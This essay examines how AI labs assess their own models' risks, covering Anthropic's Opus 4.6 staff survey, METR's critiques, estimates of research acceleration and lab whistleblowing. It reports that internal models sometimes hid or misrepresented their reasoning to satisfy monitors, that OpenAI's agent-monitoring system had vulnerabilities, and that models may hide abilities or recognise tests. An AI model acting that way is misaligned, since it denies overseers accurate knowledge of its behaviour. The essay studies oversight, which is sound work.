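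The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the answers in his review of the system card.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the second or third answer. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

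Anthropic had good reason to question the five, because several gave contradictory answers. Some thought the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with human help. But if the question confused these five, it may also have led some of the other eleven to err in the opposite direction, and Anthropic did not follow up with them. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers was a mistake because it could correct errors in only one direction.

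The answer options were also very coarse. The lowest probability was "under 50%", so the survey could not show whether staff were confident or deeply uncertain.

| | All 16 believe 1% | All 16 believe 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 0 of 16 think it likely | 0 of 16 think it likely |
| Average probability | 1% | 45% |
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.2025 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.9801 | 0.3025 |

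In the first case, Anthropic could reasonably have gone ahead. In the second, its own staff would have thought the model had almost an even chance of crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz argued that a 10% chance should have been enough to treat the model as having crossed it, and asked how many people would have had to say yes before Anthropic changed its decision.

The respondents' comments were probably better evidence than the count, because they described specific weaknesses that another engineer could check. Some said the model had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some help, had sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But they also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

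### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the risk report that Anthropic had based on the survey. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this.

METR thought the coarse answers were a significant problem. It also doubted that respondents were well calibrated, partly because developers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI helped them. It was especially sceptical that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could say what it might do with better tools.

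The survey's wording was a smaller concern. METR thought it might have led staff to understate what the model could do. The title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the stricter safety level at issue, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input into ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

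METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the five follow-ups, but found no reason in them to expect strong pressure. Mowshowitz was more suspicious, and wondered whether Anthropic had reminded the five employees how important it was not to say yes. Nothing public suggests that it did, but employees who are asked about an unusual answer can tell without a reminder which answer would cause less trouble.

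One of the five never said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the original version of its review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't answer directly.

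METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence that was not available in February. METR had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The decision turned out well, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time. METR began its review about a month after the model's release and published it after the three months in the survey question had passed. If the 16 employees had given percentages, METR could have scored their estimates.

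Another of METR's objections became more important later in the year. Anthropic had argued that the model could not *fully* automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example if it ran every experiment while people decided what to study.

### What Anthropic asked later

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by explaining the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the surrounding software, but the report left the word out.

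Anthropic's later surveys focused more on how much faster staff were working. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, the company reported that productivity had risen about fourfold. Outsiders complained that they couldn't tell what this meant, and Anthropic published more detail with its next model, Opus 4.7. By October the company was also using informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

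These polls at least collected numbers above and below any threshold. But Slack normally shows who added each emoji, so anyone with doubts has to disagree with colleagues in public. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

AI can also speed up individuals more than it speeds up the company. If a project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times faster and half waiting for training runs, it will finish 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8 times faster. For this reason, two very different estimates from the same month could both have been right. In the survey of 16, staff estimated on average that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 152%, to about 2.5 times its previous level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%.

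### Agreement on different grounds

In a March review, METR had also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developers was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak, and noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

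In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). People who were simply protecting the model would have had little reason to raise the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways this assessment could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A similar exercise reduced bias in the experiments on mock lawsuits, but whether it does so here is unknown.

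METR examined the new rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

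In each case, METR agreed with the conclusion but had less confidence in the argument for it. This matters because models are becoming more capable. Once a model gains a dangerous ability, a lab can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability, and the safeguards have to be as good as the lab believes.

A lab's record of correctly rating its models' risk as "low" is weak evidence of good judgment. No model has yet caused a catastrophe, so a lab that wrote "low" on every report without running any tests would have the same record. Ratings are better evidence when a model is close to a threshold, as happened with the threshold for the speed of Anthropic's research.

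### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has used a different threshold for automated research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when it observes or expects its models improving at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

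In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

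In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report therefore understated the acceleration of R&D. Anthropic's staff had privately written something much closer to METR's view, so their judgment seems to have been better than the company's published statement.

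METR based this finding on an assessment from 12 August to 29 October, staffed by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They used a composite score from many benchmarks to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
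|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices about how to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times |

METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to messier work.

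Because the threshold of two was in the middle of that range, careful people could look at the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

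Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, used its result to check whether a twelvefold speed-up for staff was believable. In a simple version of the argument, a model improves through more computing power and better methods, and each contributes equally. To double the total while computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If progress in methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, then

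rate of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

and tripling that rate takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra adds something for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and arrives at about ten, close to the staff's own figure.

This suggests that staff were not wildly wrong about their productivity, but the match depends on using the square root. If labour mattered more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.7, a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and the staff's estimate would look inflated again.

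### Outside checks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's pilot assessment in February and March 2026 came closest to a common check on several labs. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that it would be very hard for models at the time to disable or fool the companies' monitors. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

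METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its AI agents up to 21 July, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live systems, though METR has not verified this. Anyone at OpenAI who had relied on the system to catch a misbehaving agent had trusted it too much, but the inspection doesn't show how many people did.

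Other outside checks have been much shorter than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed to have spent only ten hours manually testing OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with three working days for Opus 4.6. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have had an outside assessment of research acceleration as deep as METR's, so other labs' reasoning may have the same faults METR found in Anthropic's, or even worse ones.

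### Whether insiders expect too little

If working at a lab made people generally complacent, they might underestimate how capable AI will become. The writer Benjamin Todd tested something close to this in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders came closest and were slightly too optimistic.

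Some of the forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

Lab insiders also came closer than METR's own staff to METR's eventual estimate of the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the labs, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

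This is good evidence against the idea that lab leaders fail to see how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence that they are good judges. Leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and progress was rapid for these 18 months, so someone who always predicted it would have done well. The forecasts also weren't independent, since one jump in ability could raise both revenue and benchmark scores.

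Leaders are not typical employees either, so Todd's scores do not refute the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's claim that ordinary lab staff underestimate progress. The scores also do not cover the most relevant judgment, which is whether a company can control its models. A chief executive can be wrong about that even after correctly predicting that a model will soon do a researcher's job.

### The space shuttle

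People who worked on the space shuttle gave very different estimates of its danger. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official investigation. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigation's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

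NASA flew 135 missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. The engineers were roughly right.

Feynman found the disagreement by asking for numbers. His later memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, describes how he gave three engineers and their manager each a piece of paper and asked how likely an engine failure was to cut a flight short. Two engineers wrote the equivalent of about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that the risk could not be quantified, then said 1 in 100,000 when pressed. If Feynman had asked only whether a failure was more or less likely than 50%, all four would have given the same answer.

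The 24 successful shuttle flights before *Challenger* reassured NASA's managers, but were weak evidence that the risk was as low as they thought. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99 to the power of 24, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The successful flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. One loss in the first 25 flights was nearly 800 times more likely under the engineers' estimate.

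The same problem applies to months of uneventful use of an AI model. METR reasonably used such evidence in its review of the survey, because a model able to replace researchers would probably have shown visible signs of this ability. But a few uneventful months are much weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster that has a small chance of happening each year.

The shuttle engineers worked most closely with the hardware and were the most worried, while the managers were further from it and closer to the launch schedule. So the shuttle also isn't evidence for a simple rule that working closely with a technology makes people complacent. NASA's engineers could draw on the failure rates of thousands of earlier rockets. AI labs have a harder task because nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI models.

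### Bias and the other explanations

A lab can underestimate a danger without being biased. Its measurements may be poor, its staff may have had too little time, or it may know more than it can publish.

Poor measurement is part of the explanation. Anthropic fell back on 16 opinions because its tests could no longer rule anything out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

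But poor measurement alone should produce errors in both directions, and the faults METR found in the survey and its write-up mostly leaned one way. The title, the table's label, the selective follow-ups, the lowest available answer, the miscounted reply and the missing word "modest" could each make the risk look smaller. If each fault had been equally likely to lean either way, all six would make the risk look smaller only 1 time in 64. That figure overstates the evidence, because the same few people probably made most of these choices and METR was looking for reasons why the risk might be higher than Anthropic said. The pattern still suggests that the team expected a certain answer before asking.

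Staff who used Opus 4.6 every day and saw it lose track of large codebases had sound reasons to expect a no, whether or not they wanted one. The survey would look much the same whether the people who wrote it hoped the model would fall short of the threshold or had simply noticed that it did.

The effects of a deadline are hard to separate from those of bias because a launch date both limits the evidence and gives people a reason to want reassurance. Anthropic could look for bias by repeating a survey two months after a launch, when nothing depends on the answer. If the same people then rated the same model as more likely to be dangerous, after allowing for what they had learned since, the launch probably influenced their first answers. More time before the launch would fix a shortage of evidence, but people who want a particular answer can also use that time to find arguments for it.

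Secrecy affects what outsiders can check more than it affects what insiders believe. Anthropic heavily redacted the acceleration assessment, which left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. But an honest lab and a biased one could publish the same redacted pages, so readers may be unable to tell them apart.

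Outside reviewers also face pressures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the acceleration assessment but no other payment. METR acknowledged, however, that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. The company could veto publication of the May and October reviews, although it redacted nothing from either.

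### Better surveys

METR's proposed changes to the survey are simple. It suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely (under 1%)", or letting people give any percentage. It wanted neutral wording, with no mention of abilities the company doesn't expect to see. It also asked for more respondents, and for Anthropic to report what access each had to the model and for how long.

Even a unanimous result from 16 people leaves a lot of room for doubt. If 17% of all staff thought the model could replace a researcher, there would still be a 5% chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them. With a sample of 100, the chance would be the same if only 3% of staff thought so. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what staff believe, but it doesn't correct the error if they all underestimate the model for the same reason.

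With percentages, Anthropic would also have to decide how to handle disagreement. Suppose 15 people say 1% and one says 60%. The average is a reassuring 4.7%, but the one person may have used the model for something the others haven't tried. If Anthropic set a limit before the survey and asked people at both extremes to explain their answers, it couldn't decide afterwards which answers to question.

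METR recommended other evidence that depends less on opinion, such as the lab's research spending and changes in how efficiently its training methods use computing power. These figures can show an acceleration even if people don't yet agree on how to describe it.

Labs could also keep a record of forecasts that can later be checked. Before each release, the people who write the risk report could state the probability that an outside reviewer will find misbehaviour they missed, or that the next model will pass a certain test within three months. After 20 or 30 forecasts, they would have a Brier score. A poor score would be a reason to have someone else write the report, though even accurate forecasts of these events wouldn't prove that they could judge the risk of a catastrophe.

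## Who speaks up inside labs and who stays silent

An employee who answers "unlikely" in a survey about a dangerous model may mean it, or she may have decided that a survey is a bad place to disagree with her employer. Similarly, an employee who reports no faults may see no danger, or she may see it and keep quiet.

### Seeing no danger or saying nothing

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have 1,000 employees, and 20 employees at each lab report that a new model is dangerous. The number who believe it is dangerous is 25 at lab A and 400 at lab B. Better protection for whistleblowers could produce at most five more reports at lab A, but up to 380 more at lab B.

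A lab could use an anonymous survey to find out whether its staff are hiding their worries or have none. If they express much more worry in the survey than in the reports they sign, many of them are keeping quiet. If they seem unworried in both, either the model is safe or they have missed the danger, and the lab would need other evidence to find out which.

Some people who never mention catastrophe have thought about it and worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 AI researchers. Most were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use. The survey covered researchers in general rather than lab staff in particular, but a lab employee who shares their view isn't hiding anything when she doesn't warn that AI could escape human control.

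### Loyalty to colleagues and to a mission

Research from outside AI suggests that loyalty can stop people from reporting wrongdoing. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness-Loyalty Tradeoff* (Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young, 2013) argues that reporting a colleague sets fairness, which means holding everyone to the same rules, against loyalty, which means standing by your own side. In the studies, people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Participants who were asked to write a short essay about the importance of fairness were also more willing to report afterward than those asked to write about loyalty.

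The essays show that these values can change people's decisions, but most of the decisions were hypothetical or minor, and nobody risked their career. Reporting a fault in a model may also feel different from reporting a colleague's misconduct, because it doesn't require accusing anyone. Still, an employee who asks for a delay a week before a launch is asking every colleague who worked on it to accept that delay.

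Loyal employees may also do wrong to benefit their employer. For *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would, for example, exaggerate the truth about their company's products or hide bad news from customers to help the company. People who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do so only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The surveys relied on self-reports and can't show that identification caused this willingness, but they suggest that generous treatment by a lab could make some staff more willing to cover for it.

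People's stated intentions to report wrongdoing are a poor guide to whether they do. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) and found that personal traits, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing all predicted the intention to report better than they predicted actual reporting. The threat of retaliation, for instance, was associated with weaker intentions but did little to distinguish people who had reported from those who hadn't. A lab employee's record is therefore better evidence of whether she will speak up than her own prediction.

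Identification can also make people more likely to report, because an employee may identify with her company's stated mission more than with its managers. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about its approach to safety. Someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may feel that the company has betrayed her by rushing a launch, and that reporting it is loyal. Abhijeet Vadera, Ruth Aguilera and Brianna Caza suggested in a 2009 review that studying what people identify with could help explain the conflicting results of research on whistleblowers.

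A lab's mission can also be a reason for silence. An employee who thinks her lab is more careful than its competitors may worry that a scandal would help a worse one. She is more likely to object if the lab has made specific promises, such as running a certain test before every release, because she can point to the promise it broke, whereas almost any launch is compatible with a general promise to benefit humanity.

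### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. He stood to lose about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

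AIWI cites an online post that puts the number of former OpenAI employees under agreements not to criticize the company at more than 500. Many of them may have had nothing critical to say and lost little by signing. But because of the agreements, nobody could tell them from the people who were keeping quiet for the money, so their silence couldn't serve as evidence that OpenAI was careful.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that without effective government oversight of AI companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept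 them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Of the seven signatories AIWI names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a lab.

### What lab staff said openly in 2026

By 2026, many more lab employees were willing to say publicly that AI was dangerous. In July, more than 1,200 signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. By September, nearly 1,400 had signed.

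Signing that statement took little courage, because senior executives signed it too. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatures show that many staff believe AI could become too dangerous, but not that they would report a fault in their own company's next model. A letter from earlier in the year is better evidence that staff are willing to oppose their employer. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time. Signing with so many others is still safer than objecting alone in a meeting.

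In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. According to Gold and colleagues, Coxon warned publicly that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at under 10% over the next decade. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for avoiding a superintelligence that people could not control. Hubinger kept his job, and soon added that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but rated the danger from present models as low.

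Hubinger's comments show that a senior employee can criticise Anthropic without leaving. But the main claim was hardly unorthodox there, because Anthropic's chief executive has also warned repeatedly that a company could lose control of its AI. Admitting that the company lacked a plan was riskier. Disputing the rating for *present* models would have contradicted the company more directly, and Hubinger did not do that.

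Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate, according to people close to the negotiations cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

David Robinson wrote or oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company after three and a half years. In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next more than any missing rule, and criticised staff's optimism that they could solve problems as they arose. Robinson wanted safeguards like those at nuclear plants, and wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's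 *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's account is unusually relevant because he was responsible for the kind of document the previous section examined. If he is right about the optimism, some of his colleagues saw the problems but thought them less serious than he did, perhaps through the kind of group denial that Bénabou modelled. Better whistleblower protection would not have made those colleagues report anything. But Robinson was describing other people's state of mind, and he had his own reasons to think leaving was justified.

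### The Axios report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in late November, is the broadest account of private worry. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits before safety.

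Many of these worries were about specific behaviour. The sources said that advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Someone who reports this has noticed a fault and thinks it is serious, so it seems that not everyone who works closely with a model comes to over-trust it.

The report can't show how common the worry is. Some of the sources were outside the companies, "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and a journalist writing about alarm will mostly hear from people who are alarmed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model. The two companies' leaders have also given similar warnings in public, so it is harder to say that they are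 unaware of the danger. Executives and staff may disagree less about the size of the risk than about what is worth giving up to reduce it.

The sources spoke anonymously to a reporter, which suggests that they saw a risk in using their own names or didn't expect their internal channels to be enough. AIWI found 16 other cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, OpenAI insiders said in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. Six of the 16 cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. AIWI took the cases from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Reporters may also pay more attention to OpenAI than to smaller labs.

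### Surveys of silence

According to Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, 82% of AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. This is the most quoted figure on silence, and Mousicos (2026) reported it in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. Of those who explained their silence, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing shares.

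This figure isn't a usable estimate for lab staff. "AI workers" is a far wider group than the employees of a few labs, and no available account explains how Movchan recruited them, so we can't tell whether they represent either group. The question was also very broad, asking whether someone had ever stayed quiet in an internal meeting about safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. A salesperson who once let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy would count, and so would a researcher who said nothing in a meeting but filed a detailed report that afternoon.

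The best-designed survey of lab staff has no published results. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and the university's ethics board approved it. Its questions cover what concerns people are aware of, how their company handles those concerns and what stops people from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, but the survey includes questions about details only insiders would know, to check that they work at a lab.

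Anonymity should make the answers more honest, but AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so staff who distrust their company may be the most eager to take part. A random sample would reduce this problem, but only a lab has the employee list needed to draw one. For now, the evidence about why lab staff stay silent comes mostly from interviews and individual cases.

### Why people who see a danger keep quiet

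Fear of retaliation is the best-supported of the possible reasons for staying silent. In *Call on AI companies*, a post urging labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, current and former staff said that many colleagues didn't know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Campaigners collected these remarks, so they may not be representative, but at least some lab staff probably have such worries.

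Public cases give staff some reason to fear speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said its decision had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, note that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation. The uncertainty can discourage others even if OpenAI is telling the truth, since colleagues can't check either account.

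Confidentiality rules are another obstacle to speaking up. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that in October, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Washenko's (2026) *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* reports that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety group. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved before it could judge the dismissals. A company has much more reason to punish someone who gives away a model's design than someone who reveals that a safety test failed.

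These rules may do more to change what people say than to stop them from speaking. Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson used their own names and mostly discussed risk or culture in general, while AIWI found that anonymous insiders tended to raise more specific operational concerns. An employee can probably say publicly that AI may kill everyone and keep her job, but she may not be able to say which test a model recently failed, even though outsiders could do more with that information.

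Staff who speak up anonymously may not stay anonymous. AIWI says that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and emails to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Companies have to investigate leaks because some involve real secrets, but the same tool would also identify whistleblowers.

Money clearly mattered under OpenAI's old exit agreements, but it is harder to say how much it matters now. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), some people online responded to Robinson's essay by demanding that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. One joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. The joke is meant to discredit those who leave, but if it is true, it also implies that colleagues who still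 need the money are keeping similar worries to themselves.

Some people stay quiet to keep their influence. In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, that drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of the report, who said that many of those who shared concerns thought they would probably lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. This can be a sound reason for silence, but there may always be a more important decision ahead, so someone who keeps saving her influence may never use it.

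There is no comparable evidence that attachment to a model keeps people from reporting a danger they have recognised. Blake Lemoine, the lab employee whose attachment is best documented, went public on LaMDA's behalf. If attachment matters, it probably does so earlier, by making a fault seem minor, so that the employee never recognises a danger to report. Loyalty to colleagues is a more plausible reason for silence than fondness for the model, though the evidence for it comes from outside AI.

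### Legal protection

Existing laws protect some lab staff who report some dangers to some people. The table covers the main laws and the leading federal proposal.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Public and private employees | Violations of any law or regulation |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of large AI developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 |
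| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious public dangers and security failures involving AI |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |

According to LawAI, a legal research group, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to a government agency or inside their company, and bans company policies that prevent them from doing so. But a lab can build something dangerous without breaking the law, and the protections cover only reports of legal violations.

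SB 53 was meant to fill this gap. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no other law. The danger must be very large, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep them informed about what happens to their reports.

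The main weakness of SB 53 is that it protects so few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who works on making the model faster and notices something alarming may not qualify, because assessing risk isn't her job. In the example from the first section, staff recognized 30 of 100 serious faults as serious and reported 12 of them. If people covered by SB 53 saw half of those 30, and the law raised their chance of reporting from 40% to 60%, reports would rise from 12 to 15.

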